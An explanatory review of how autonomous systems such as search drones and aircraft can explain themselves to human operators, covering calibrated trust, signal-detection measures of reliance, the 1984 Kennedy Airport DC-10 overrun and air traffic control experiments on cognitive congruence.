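# Explanation and Transparency for Human Operators of Autonomous Systems

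## What the operator of an autonomous system needs to know

An autonomous system is a machine that works out, at least partly for itself, how to achieve a goal a person has given it. Examples include search drones, self-driving vehicles and some software agents. The operator supervises, directs or works alongside the system while it runs. Research on explanation and transparency concerns what the system should show the operator, and when, so that the operator relies on it when it is right and steps in when it is wrong.

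Ordinary automation raises a milder version of the same question, since it only carries out the specific actions its designers built in. *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a report from the office of the U.S. Air Force's chief scientist, then Mica Endsley, described autonomy as going further, to software that can respond to situations nobody programmed or anticipated. That ability makes such machines attractive, but it also makes their behavior hard for the operator to check, because nobody has specified what the machine should do in a situation nobody anticipated.

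*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) lists several ways an operator can step in: making a new plan, overriding a decision, withdrawing a permission and taking temporary control. "On the loop" means that the person watches and may intervene, but the machine does not wait for approval. Any of these interventions does harm if the machine was right, and the operator may have only a minute or two to choose.

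### Perception, goals and actions

The second volume of the Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019) describes a machine's reasoning as perception, followed by goal generation and then action selection. Perception turns sensor readings into a claim about the world, such as "there is a person down there". Goal generation determines what to try to achieve given that claim, which may mean dropping what the machine was doing. There are usually several ways to achieve the goal, and action selection picks one.

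Agrawal and Cleland-Huang work with search drones that go through all three steps of perceiving, choosing a goal and acting. Onboard software looks for people in the video. When it detects one with enough confidence, the drone switches from searching to tracking and steers to follow the person. In one simulated mission, a drone mistook a ball for a person and began following it. The goal and the action would have been right for a person, so only the perception was wrong, and on a map the mistake would look just like a success.

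When a drone changes course by mistake, the right correction depends on which stage of its decision went wrong. The operator needs to check the image after a false detection, change the drone's priorities if it chose a bad goal, and give it a new route if it planned a bad one. An operator who knows only that the drone has changed course cannot tell which correction is needed, and can do little except take over the whole job or leave the drone alone.

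### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who oversee automation are slow to notice that something has gone wrong, and then slow to work out what. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. The U.S. Air Force volume traces it to a loss of situation awareness, that is, of the ability to perceive what is going on, understand what it means and project what will happen next. It gives three causes of this loss. Interfaces often provide little feedback about the state of the system. People are bad at monitoring, and their vigilance can decline after as little as half an hour. And they take in information more passively when they watch a system than when they control it.

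Zacharias and colleagues use several accidents, including a landing at Kennedy Airport in New York, to illustrate the danger of trusting a machine too much. The National Transportation Safety Board described the landing in *Safety Recommendation(s) A-84-123 and -124* (1984), a letter to the head of the Federal Aviation Administration. On February 28, 1984, a Scandinavian Airlines DC-10 with 177 people aboard was approaching in low cloud and drizzle. Its autothrottle, a device that adjusts engine thrust to hold a speed the crew has selected, developed an intermittent fault and began to accelerate the airplane. At about 150 feet, the airplane was flying at about 208 knots instead of the target 168. It floated some 4,700 feet down the runway before touching down, ran off the far end and stopped with its nose in a tidal waterway. Everyone got out, some with injuries.

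The NTSB's account complicates the claim by Zacharias and colleagues that the crew never detected the excess speed. The captain called out "high" at about 150 feet. He also knew that the autothrottle had malfunctioned on the first leg of the flight, ten hours earlier, but he had had more than five years of good experience with such systems. About 20 seconds before touchdown, the copilot took manual control of the airplane's attitude but still did not correct the speed. The NTSB included overreliance on the autothrottle in the probable cause, along with the crew's disregard for speed-monitoring procedures and the decision to land rather than go around.

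The investigators cited two pieces of research that help explain this. In a laboratory study by Kessel and Wickens, people who controlled a system by hand noticed failures faster and more accurately than people who watched an autopilot control it. Wiener and Curry argued that moderately reliable equipment may be the most dangerous kind, because it works often enough to seem dependable and its users get little practice at handling failures. The investigators also thought the wording of the warning mattered. They wrote that the accident might possibly have been averted if the captain had called "plus 40" instead of reporting only that the speed was high.

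An autothrottle is among the simplest automated systems. It has one goal, which the crew chooses, and the crew can check its performance by comparing the selected value with the actual one. The operator of an autonomous system may have to notice that the goal itself has changed, without a selected value on the panel to compare it with.

### Where the doctrine comes from

Much of the vocabulary for dealing with this problem comes from Greg Zacharias, who succeeded Endsley as the Air Force's chief scientist in 2015. His 2016 slide briefing *Autonomous Horizons*, which has the same title as the series, set out ways to improve people's trust in autonomous systems. The first, which he called cognitive congruence, was to design the system, at a high level, so that it breaks a problem down the way people do. The next was transparency, the degree to which the operator can see and understand what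 the machine is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. Ideally the machine would explain itself. If it could not, Zacharias wanted its human teammate to be able to "drill down and trace it" by opening successive layers of a record, from a summary down to the raw data. He also called for machines that monitor their own health, and for people and machines to train together.

The 2019 volume rearranged these ideas into four "tenets of trust":

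- Cognitive congruence and transparency now form a single tenet. The machine should approach a problem much as a proficient person would. Whether or not designers can manage that, the operator needs some means of following how it reached a decision.
- Situation awareness, in this list, is something the machine needs too. It should keep track of its own condition and its surroundings, and use both to estimate how much confidence its next decisions deserve.
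- Human-systems integration covers the interface: natural communication, enough bandwidth, and room for the operator to ask about goals and roles as well as the immediate task.
- Human-system teaming and training should give each side a working model of the other, including how the other behaves when something has broken.

Under the first tenet, congruence is the preferred design, but the operator should have traceability in any case. A machine could be traceable without being at all congruent, as a chess program might be if it searched millions of positions and kept a perfect log.

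Zacharias and colleagues present the tenets as a response to six barriers to trust, several of which they credit to the *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. The barriers are machine thinking that is not analogous to human thinking; low transparency and traceability; a machine's lack of awareness of itself or its environment; poor mutual understanding of common goals; unnatural interfaces; and a lack of joint training. The origin of the list is hard to trace because Zacharias was a member of the Board's study and had already included the first five barriers in slides that describe the Board's report as not yet released.

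The Defense Science Board's list differs from the Air Force list in two ways that matter to an operator. Where the Air Force list has training, the Board's has systems that learn, whose abilities drift away from what the testers approved. Instead of transparency, the Board asks for four separate things: that teammates can observe the machine's state, predict what it will do, redirect it in time, and audit it afterwards from an unalterable and comprehensible record of its reasoning. Auditors can read that record after the aircraft has landed, but an operator deciding whether to intervene needs the relevant part of it immediately.

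### A search aircraft leaves its lane

Suppose an unpiloted aircraft is searching the sea for survivors, flying up and down its assigned lane, when its infrared camera picks up a contact off to one side. The software estimates a 0.62 probability that the contact is a life raft. Its threshold for investigating is 0.5, so it suspends its current goal and adopts a new one, inspecting the contact. The aircraft can get there in six minutes by one route or nine by another, and it takes the nine-minute route.

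The case is invented, but Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's drones make the same switch from searching to investigating. Without help from the machine, the operator sees only an aircraft turning out of its lane. The cause could be a navigation fault, a gust, a false detection or a real sighting of the search target.

Each stage raises a different question for the operator. For perception, a confidence of 0.62 is modest. If it is accurate, about 38 of every hundred contacts with that rating will not be rafts, so a wasted trip doesn't mean that anything has malfunctioned. If the detector habitually overrates warm debris, the true figure could be far lower, and the operator couldn't tell from the number alone. For goals, the threshold of 0.5 is a policy that someone chose. A rescue coordinator might well want it lower, since missing a raft is worse than making a detour, or might want the aircraft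 to finish its lane first because another aircraft is closer to the contact.

When a planner chooses a nine-minute route over a six-minute one, the choice looks like a mistake, and a conscientious operator may be tempted to correct it. The shorter route might cross a squall or pass out of radio range. Or the planner might be using an old weather map, and the squall has gone. The right response depends on which of these is true, and the operator can find out only if the system recorded why it rejected the shorter route and the interface lets the operator see that reason in time to act on it.

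### The case for transparency, in five premises

Zacharias and colleagues argue that in many applications people need above all to understand a decision and to be able to correct the process behind it, even if the decisions are then less than optimal. Some people doubt that this is necessary, and the paper quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun: "How important is the interpretability of your taxi driver?" Zacharias and colleagues reply in a footnote that it starts to matter once the driver has taken you to the wrong airport, but they concede that for some applications it may not matter much.

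That reply assumes that showing operators the reasoning does in fact help them. Spelled out, the argument for thinking so has five premises:

1. Engineers can record the machine's reasoning.
2. The account that reaches the operator is true to that reasoning.
3. The operator understands the account in the time available.
4. The operator's trust then moves toward the machine's actual reliability.
5. The operator relies on the machine more appropriately as a result, and the outcomes improve.

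Any one of the five can fail while the others hold. If each held nine times in ten, independently, all five would hold only about six times in ten.

The search aircraft's log can easily include the rating, the threshold and the travel times of both routes. But if a neural network produced the 0.62, the log may include every number the network computed and still contain nothing that a person would recognize as a reason for it. The Defense Science Board warned that the "reasoning" of such algorithms may take a strikingly different path from a human decision-maker's.

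An explanation can also be clear but false. Suppose the aircraft turned because a fuel rule barred it from the far end of the lane, but the separate software that writes its messages listed the most recent strong contact as the reason. The operator would read a plausible message about a life raft and have no reason to doubt it.

Operators can also fail to understand a system because it presents too much information at once. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang showed 26 students, all familiar with drones, recordings of missions in which several drones reported events and explained their responses. Of these students, 83% could not understand or check all the simultaneous events. The researchers then changed the display so that a detailed explanation appeared only when a drone's confidence was low. This reduces clutter, but it also means that a drone gives no detailed explanation when it is confident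 but wrong. Zacharias and colleagues, who advocate transparency, also warn that a machine that displays its calculations may bury critical information and add to the operator's workload.

Trust is the operator's willingness to depend on the machine. Zacharias and colleagues cite research suggesting that people trust a machine more as they come to understand its decisions accurately, but more trust is an improvement only if the machine is reliable enough to justify it. An operator who learned that the raft detector gives false alarms for warm debris ought to trust it less. The goal is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the machine's reliability, so a study that reports only higher trust has not shown that calibration improved. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, a review of US military research, found that defense programs had put more effort into building features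 such as transparency into machines than into studying trust in human-machine teams directly. They judged such features "necessary, but not sufficient" for calibrating trust. However, these features may not be necessary, since an operator might learn how far to rely on a machine from its track record alone.

Reliance is whether the operator accepts the machine's output, checks it or overrides it. Operators can get this wrong even when they have good information. The captain at Kennedy knew about the earlier fault and said the speed was high, but the crew went on with the landing. The interface can also be an obstacle. Zacharias and colleagues note that an operator with well-founded suspicions about a machine may still choose not to redirect it because doing so is too much work.

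## Calibrated trust and how it is measured

The most widely used definition of trust comes from research on people at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what someone else does, based on the expectation that they will do something important, without being able to watch or control them. Because trust in this sense is a willingness to take a risk, a person can trust someone without actually taking one.

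Mayer and colleagues defined trust for a trusted party that seems to act with a will of its own, so the definition needs some adjustment for machines. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, adopts a version that ties trust to a "contract", meaning a particular thing the machine should do in a particular context. A machine is trustworthy for a contract if it can fulfill it. An operator can therefore trust a search aircraft to hold its lane but distrust its ability to recognize a life raft.

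An operator may trust a machine more or less than it deserves. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, describes examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* kept trusting its navigation system after it malfunctioned, and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in paper mills distrusted automated controllers and rejected them, and so lost some of the benefit of automation.

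Operators' trust in a system can also differ from their reliance on it, which is how much they use it in practice. An operator may trust a route planner but fly the route by hand because she has no time to set the planner up or setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Another operator, with nine aircraft to watch, may accept a route she doubts because she has no time to work out a better one. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both and found that the correlation between them across people was quite low on average.

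### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe the fit between trust and machine with a simple graph. The machine's capability runs along the bottom and the operator's trust up the side. On the diagonal, trust matches capability, and Lee and See call this calibration. Above the line lies overtrust, which leads to misuse, or relying on the machine when one shouldn't. Below it lies distrust, which leads to disuse, or rejecting help that would have been good. (Whether a machine's own stated confidence is accurate is a separate question, although engineers also call that calibration.)

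An operator can judge a system's average reliability correctly and still misjudge how much it varies with conditions. Suppose a raft detector is right 95% of the time in clear air and 60% of the time in haze, and the two conditions are equally common. An operator who expects 80% in clear air and 75% in haze has the average exactly right. But the detector's accuracy falls by 35 percentage points in haze, while the operator's expectation falls by only 5. Lee and See call this poor resolution. An operator who expected 99% and 64% would trust the detector slightly too much in both conditions, but would know far better when to double-check its results.

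Specificity describes what the operator's trust applies to. An operator with high functional specificity trusts the navigation and the detector separately. If functional specificity is low, one bad detection lowers the operator's trust in the whole aircraft, or one smooth landing raises it. Temporal specificity describes how closely trust follows changes over time. An operator with high temporal specificity becomes more careful when the haze arrives, while one with low temporal specificity adjusts only after a season of experience.

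A general disposition to trust does not necessarily make people worse at monitoring automation. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation detected 53.4% of failures when the machine's reliability was constant, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to a particular machine, but they present this as a possibility to investigate.

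### Three things trust can rest on

Lee and See divide the information that trust is based on into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and has done, including how reliably. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the operator is using it for that. The three correspond roughly to ability, integrity and benevolence, the qualities that Mayer and colleagues say make a person trustworthy.

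An operator who has watched the raft detector for a month has performance information. If she also knows that it responds to warm shapes of a certain size, she has process information, and can work out that a sun-warmed oil drum will cause a false detection even if she has never seen that happen. If she knows that its designers meant it for open water, she will be wary of it near a harbor. Lee and See think such inferences are quite important. Trust tends to survive a single surprise when it rests on several kinds of information, but can be fragile when it rests on only one.

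Most of what people call transparency supplies process information, which could let an operator foresee a failure before the track record contains one, but can also mislead. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) uses the term "trustworthiness cue" for any information that can feed into someone's judgment of a system, such as an accuracy figure, an explanation or a page of documentation. A cue can raise trust whether or not the system deserves it, so researchers have to check whether the added trust is warranted.

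### What researchers record

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. Miller describes one of the older questionnaires, by Jian and colleagues, which has 12 items on topics from deceit to reliability. Such scales are useful, but they don't always measure the same thing. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) compared two published trust scales in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* and concluded that they measure different constructs. Webb and Hunt (2026) add in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* that people interpret the same words differently and have different ideas of what a robot is.

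Trust scores and reliability are also measured in different units. There is no conversion between them, so a researcher cannot say whether a trust score of 4 out of 5 is too high or too low for a machine that is right 75% of the time. If the score falls when the machine gets worse, trust has moved in the right direction, but the researcher still cannot tell where the operator is relative to Lee and See's diagonal. The researcher could instead ask the operator how many of the next hundred recommendations will be right. The answer would be in the same units as reliability, but it would measure only the operator's expectation and leave out willingness.

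Alternatively, researchers measure behavior by counting how often operators accept or override recommendations. Acceptance alone overstates reliance because it includes cases where the operator would have made the same choice without the advice. One remedy is to have people decide first, then show them the advice and let them change their answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this method to separate four results. When the person was right and the machine wrong, keeping the first answer is correct self-reliance and changing it is over-reliance. When the machine was right and the person wrong, changing the answer is correct reliance on the AI and keeping it is incorrect self-reliance. The drawback is that operators who must answer first are doing a different task from those who see the recommendation straight away.

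How operators check the system's work is a third kind of evidence about trust. An operator who opens the infrared image before every approval has little trust in the system, even with a perfect acceptance rate. Logging what operators open, and for how long, records this checking. Webb and Hunt also discuss gaze and pupil size as signs of trust, and propose another, how closely a person's movements synchronize with the robot's. Eye tracking requires people to wear or sit in front of sensors, which rules it out for many real missions.

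### Telling good advice from bad

Whatever else a study records, the central evidence is a table with four cells.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Hit | Miss (disuse) |
| **Advice is wrong** | False alarm (misuse) | Correct rejection |

The terms "sensitivity" and "bias" come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well a person can tell two things apart from how readily the person says yes. Here the two things are right and wrong advice. The operator forms an impression of how sound each recommendation is and accepts it if that impression is above some cutoff. Right advice tends to leave a better impression than wrong advice, but the two sets of impressions overlap. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the averages of the two sets. Bias, written *c*, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint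 between those averages.

Let *H* be the share of right advice the operator accepts and *F* the share of wrong advice the operator accepts. Then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.9) is about 1.28. The formulas assume that both sets of impressions are bell-shaped and equally spread. A *d′* of zero means the operator cannot tell right advice from wrong at all. A negative *c* means a leaning toward acceptance, and a positive *c* a leaning toward refusal. Some researchers treat the machine's error as the signal to detect, which suits the approach of Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. Relabeling the cells in that way leaves *d′* unchanged and reverses the sign of *c*.

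For example, a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Each decision has only two options, so rejecting a wrong recommendation leads to the correct decision. One operator accepts 90% of the right recommendations and 90% of the wrong ones. When an explanation is added to each recommendation, both rates rise to 95%. A second operator accepts 90% of the right recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones.

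| Operator accepts | Right accepted | Right rejected | Wrong accepted | Wrong rejected | Correct decisions | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of everything | 72 | 8 | 18 | 2 | 74 | 0 | −1.28 |
| 95% of everything | 76 | 4 | 19 | 1 | 77 | 0 | −1.64 |
| 90% of right, 40% of wrong | 72 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 84 | 1.53 | −0.51 |

With the explanation, the operator accepts more advice and correct decisions rise from 74 to 77. The whole gain comes from agreeing more often with a machine that is usually right. The operator is no better at spotting bad advice, and one more error gets through. Removing the operator would have produced a larger gain, since accepting all the advice gives 80 correct decisions. The operator who accepts 40% of the wrong advice is the only one who is telling good advice from bad and the only one who outperforms the machine alone.

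*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment in which 131 students chose between uninhabited vehicles for 200 missions, with advice from an aid that was right 75% of the time. In half of the missions, the display also showed how the aid had reached its advice. With this added information, people accepted more of the right advice and became better at telling right advice from wrong, as measured by *d′*. They also became more inclined to agree with the aid and rated their trust in it higher. They rejected no more of the wrong advice than they did without the information, although a close look at the display would have revealed the aid's mistakes. The aid was equally reliable in both halves, so the higher ratings don't show whether people's trust came closer to matching that reliability or moved further from it.

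Comparing accuracy alone can miss a change in bias. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, some with help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Here *d′* and *c* describe judgments about the puzzle itself, so a lower *c* means that people needed less evidence to declare a theme present. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But compared with people who had no AI, *c* was 0.19 lower among those who saw a recommendation and 0.34 lower among those who also saw an explanation and signs of uncertainty.

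### When accepting advice is rational

How far an operator ought to lean toward acceptance depends on what the mistakes cost. Let *p* be the probability that a particular recommendation is wrong, *A* the cost of accepting it if it is wrong, and *R* the cost of rejecting it if it is right. Accepting then costs *pA* on average and rejecting costs (1 − *p*)*R*. The operator should accept when *pA* is less than (1 − *p*)*R*, which rearranges to

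*p* < *R* / (*A* + *R*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the operator should accept any advice that is more likely right than wrong. If accepting an error is four times as bad as rejecting good advice, the highest acceptable chance of error falls to 20%, which is exactly the machine's error rate in the example above. Raising acceptance from 90% to 95% then avoids four wrongful rejections but adds one accepted error, so the explanation brings no net benefit. If accepting an error is more than four times as bad, the explanation does harm.

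For the aircraft looking for survivors, the balance of harms is reversed. Its contact had a 0.62 probability of being a life raft, so *p*, the chance of a false contact, is 0.38. Suppose that abandoning a real raft is 20 times as bad as a wasted detour. The operator should then let the aircraft investigate unless *p* exceeds 20/21, or about 95%. The aircraft's fixed threshold of 0.5 would make sense only if a detour and a lost crew mattered equally. Checking the image first is worthwhile if it does less harm than the expected harm of the better choice without checking. Here that choice is to investigate, with an expected harm of 0.38 of a detour, so a glance would be worthwhile but a ten-minute analysis probably wouldn't.

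Calibrated trust supplies the *p* in this rule. The operator's acceptance rate need not equal the machine's reliability. An operator who accepts 80% of an 80%-reliable machine's advice at random makes 68 correct decisions out of 100, compared with 80 from accepting everything. A cautious operator can also be well calibrated. With the same machine, a *d′* of 1.53, and accepting wrong advice four times as bad as rejecting right advice, the best cutoff is neutral, and the operator accepts about 78% of right advice and 22% of wrong advice. A researcher who counted every rejection of right advice as disuse would penalize this operator for using the best cutoff.

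The rule assumes that an operator who rejects wrong advice does something better instead. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, drop that assumption and compare the machine's expected payoff with that of the person's own judgment. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements between the two in which the person follows the machine. The appropriate level is the one a rational decision-maker with the same information would choose.

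Appropriate reliance is commonly defined as accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. One objection is that, by this standard, an operator who accepts a recommendation with a 95% chance of being right has over-relied whenever it turns out wrong. The standard can also lead to contradictory diagnoses. Suppose 80 of 100 recommendations are right, and an operator who can't tell good advice from bad accepts 95% of each kind. The operator wrongly accepts 19 and wrongly rejects only four, which looks like over-reliance. But if both mistakes are equally serious, the operator would do better by accepting even more.

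Guo and colleagues therefore divide the lost payoff into the loss from going with the machine too often or too seldom overall, and the loss from choosing the wrong occasions, given how often people go with it. People who misjudge the machine's overall accuracy may benefit from being told the figure, while those who choose the wrong occasions may need a better display or a reason to pay attention. Separating the two losses requires knowing what the person would have decided alone, which experimenters can arrange but managers of a working control room usually can't.

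*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) shows both kinds of loss in a reanalysis of ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When person and machine disagreed, people switched to the machine's answer 34% of the time if it was right and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. Those averages imply a *d′* of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63, so people were poor at telling when the machine was right and reluctant to follow it. People initially disagreed with right advice in 21% of all cases and with wrong advice in 13%. Per hundred cases, they therefore settled between 17 and 18 disagreements correctly, whereas always deferring to the machine would have settled 21 correctly.

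These tasks involved taking advice, not supervising aircraft, and the result depends on the machine being more accurate than the person, as it was in most of these datasets. In the model used by Berger and colleagues, leaning toward skepticism is better when the person is more accurate. The stakes also matter. Webb and Hunt point out that a mission can require more trust at one moment than at the next. In the terms used here, the acceptable chance of error changes when the consequences of an error change, even if the machine's performance stays the same.

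### What a study must include

Much of the literature is about what raises trust. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) pooled 30 studies and found a medium-sized average effect, 0.48 of a standard deviation, for the factors studied. This finding helps a designer who already knows that operators trust a good machine too little, but designers can't use it to identify such machines.

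Miller sets out what an experiment needs to show that an explanation calibrates trust. Participants must do a task with a measurable result. They must know that they have something to lose by trusting wrongly. They must be free to choose whether to rely on the machine, so that their actions can show their trust. The experimenter must also vary how trustworthy the machine is, to see whether participants' trust changes with it.

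In one recommended design, each participant learns about two machines, one of which the experimenter has made worse, for instance by adding random noise. Some participants get an explanation while learning about the machines, and others don't. They then choose which machine will handle each new task, before seeing its answer. If the explanation works, the participants who had it will pick the better machine more often than the others. This tests whether trust matches a machine's overall reliability, but not whether people catch a good machine's occasional bad answer, since they choose before seeing the answer. To test that, the experimenter has to show them right and wrong recommendations from the same machine and report how often they accept each kind.

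A study fails this test if the machine never errs. Without wrong advice, *F* and therefore *d′* cannot be calculated. An operator who accepts everything without looking gets the same perfect score as one who checks each recommendation and would have caught any mistake. Logs would show that the second operator checked the recommendations, but not whether those checks would catch errors.

A handful of errors still gives only a rough estimate of how often an operator accepts wrong recommendations. If an operator sees 20 wrong recommendations and accepts eight, the estimated rate is 40%, with a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points either way. A machine that is wrong once in a thousand times would have to make about 20,000 recommendations to produce 20 errors. Experimenters therefore use machines that are wrong far more often, such as 25% of the time in the vehicle experiment and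 30% in the word puzzles. But people who see an error every few minutes have good reason to stay alert, and an operator who has not seen one for a year may behave quite differently.

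## Cognitive congruence, or machines that approach problems as people do

An operator can often judge a machine's advice only by comparing it with what she would have done herself. If the machine works through the problem as she does, she can follow its steps and may notice where one goes wrong. This is the appeal of cognitive congruence, which Zacharias and colleagues define as the degree to which person and machine correspond in their "underlying cognitive representations and processes". They extend an older idea from psychology, that people are uncomfortable when their own beliefs conflict. An operator whose machine assesses the situation differently than she does faces a similar conflict, and may stop trusting the machine's assessment.

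In the only example of congruence in Zacharias's 2016 slides, the stages of Endsley's model of situation awareness roughly match those of the JDL model, a standard scheme for combining data from many sensors. But the stages of two models can match even when everything that happens within them differs, so the example sets a low standard for congruence.

### Frames and signs

The 2019 volume explains congruence through two ideas about how people interpret what they see. A sign is something a person takes to stand for something else. A frame, an idea from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, is a remembered outline of a familiar kind of situation, with gaps for the details of the current one. For example, a traffic jam is a sign that the driver will be late for work in the frame of a morning commute, but a sign that dinner will be late in the frame of a trip to a restaurant.

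Person and machine are congruent, on this account, when they act within the same frame at the same moment. Zacharias and colleagues then distinguish three cases, which the search aircraft can illustrate:

- Both interpret the same object in the same way. The aircraft and the operator both take a warm spot on the infrared image for a life raft.
- They interpret different but related objects as meaning the same thing. The aircraft detects the warm spot, the operator notices an orange shape in the ordinary video, and both conclude that there are survivors.
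- They respond to unrelated objects that point to different conclusions. The aircraft turns toward the warm spot, while the operator sees bad weather coming and wants to cut the search short. They then have a conflict to resolve.

The list leaves out what may be the most common kind of disagreement, in which the operator and the detector look at the same warm spot but the operator thinks it is an oil drum. It also includes little about how to tell when their frames differ. For example, an operator who has stopped searching and is trying to get a damaged aircraft home will find a new contact a distraction, even if she and the detector agree about what it is. The volume acknowledges that nobody has settled what a frame is, or at what level of abstraction a person and a machine could share one.

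### Same answer, same picture, same steps

A machine can match a person in its outputs, its representations or its processes. Outputs match when the machine gives the answer the person would have given. Representations match when the machine and the person treat the same things as similar. Processes match when both take corresponding steps. A pocket calculator gives the same output as a person doing long multiplication, but uses a different process.

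Researchers in air traffic control call this kind of likeness strategic conformance. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015), Westin, Borst and Hilburn define it as the match between a machine's problem-solving style and an individual's, where style covers both the solution and the reasoning behind it. In their experiments, though, they record what a controller did and have the machine suggest something similar, without trying to reproduce the controller's reasoning.

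Machine-learning researchers can measure the match between representations more directly. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) describes one standard method, in which researchers tabulate how similar people find every pair of items in a set, make the same table from a model's internal activity, and correlate the two. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a related approach based on "odd-one-out" choices. Du and colleagues analyzed 4.7 million such choices about 1,854 objects, made by people and by two models that are now old, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. They reduced each set of choices to 66 dimensions, such as how animal-related an object is, and found that the models' dimensions aligned strongly with the human ones.

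Matching answers are weak evidence of matching representations. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models' ratings of sentences agreed fairly well with people's. Agreement on the whole pattern of similarities among the sentences was substantially lower, and also lower than the agreement between two people.

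Engineers can also train a model to be more human-like in this sense. According to *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), which surveys this work on vision models, aligning a model with human similarity judgments helps it retrieve related images but may make it worse at telling categories apart. As far as its authors knew, nobody had yet investigated whether models with more human-like representations have features that people find easier to interpret, though the case for congruence assumes something like this.

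### Neighboring ideas

Congruence is different from a shared mental model, which the Air Force volume proposes joint training to build. A mental model of a teammate is knowledge about the teammate, and it doesn't require the two to think alike. A pilot can know exactly how an autothrottle behaves even though it is nothing like her, and two people who think alike may not know that they do. An operator could therefore learn to predict a machine that works nothing like a person, and so get much of the expected benefit of congruence without it.

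Cognitive congruence also differs from a human-like manner and from value alignment. A chatty voice or an expressive face does not reveal how a machine plans a route, and may lead people to credit it with abilities it lacks. Value alignment concerns which outcomes the machine pursues. Two rescue coordinators might reason in identical steps from identical information and still disagree about how much fuel to risk for a doubtful contact. A machine could also share all the operator's priorities and pursue them by methods she would never think of.

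### The argument and its premises

Zacharias and colleagues say that when a machine's approach is nothing like a person's, people worry that it may be faulty or that nobody has validated it. Concluding that machines should approach problems as people do, so that operators' trust is well placed, requires several further assumptions. People must have a way of solving the problem that is settled enough to copy, and engineers must be able to copy it without losing much performance. Operators must recognize the likeness, and accept or understand the machine's advice more readily because of it. Most importantly, the likeness must increase their acceptance of good advice more than their acceptance of bad advice.

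In presenting the idea, Zacharias and colleagues cite research on how people make sense of situations, but no experiment that varied congruence and measured its effect on trust. The closest experiments come from air traffic control. Two aircraft are in conflict if, on their present courses, they will come closer than the required separation, typically 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. A controller can usually resolve a conflict in many ways, such as by turning one or both aircraft left or right, sooner or later. Researchers can therefore record a controller's own solution and later present it as a machine's advice, alongside other advice that would work just as well.

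### Controllers who rejected themselves

The MUFASA project, which began in 2011, tested whether air traffic controllers would accept a machine that solves problems as they do. *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?* (Hilburn, Westin and Borst, 2014) reports the main results, and an article in *Leonardo Times* describes the largest trial. In that trial, sixteen Irish controllers who handle cruising traffic worked through simulated scenarios with an aid that suggested solutions to conflicts. Half the time, the suggestion was a disguised replay of the controller's own solution from an earlier session. The other half of the time, it was a colleague's different solution to the same conflict. The controllers accepted their own solutions more often, agreed with them more and responded to them faster.

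But controllers also rejected 61 of 256 replays of their own solutions, or 23.8%, according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a description of the follow-up project. If controllers reject nearly a quarter of their own solutions when they think a machine produced them, closer imitation alone will not produce full acceptance. Controllers may be prejudiced against machines, they may dislike advice from anyone, or they may not solve the same problem the same way twice.

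Westin and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in a follow-up with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees just starting on-the-job training and five experienced. They all first solved the same right-angle conflict four times, with other scenarios mixed in so that they wouldn't recognize it. Two weeks later they received advice on it that followed either their own pattern or a colleague's.

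The trainees accepted 14 of the 18 suggestions that matched their own style (77.8%) and 12 of the 18 that didn't (66.7%). A difference of two decisions is well within chance, as the researchers' test confirmed, so it is weak support for the MUFASA result even though it points the same way. The experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 suggestions of all kinds, which left no room for conformance to make a difference. Some said afterwards that they had accepted advice they didn't agree with. One said they "had no reason to distrust" any of it, which was reasonable because the researchers had told everyone that each suggestion would solve the conflict.

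The researchers tested for prejudice by telling the experienced controllers that some advice came from a fellow controller and some from automation. The label had no visible effect on acceptance. On a sliding scale, however, participants leaned slightly toward rating the "human" advice as safer and closer to what they would have done themselves, although the solutions under the two labels were identical. With so few participants this is only a hint, but it suggests that similarity ratings can reflect attitudes unrelated to the solution.

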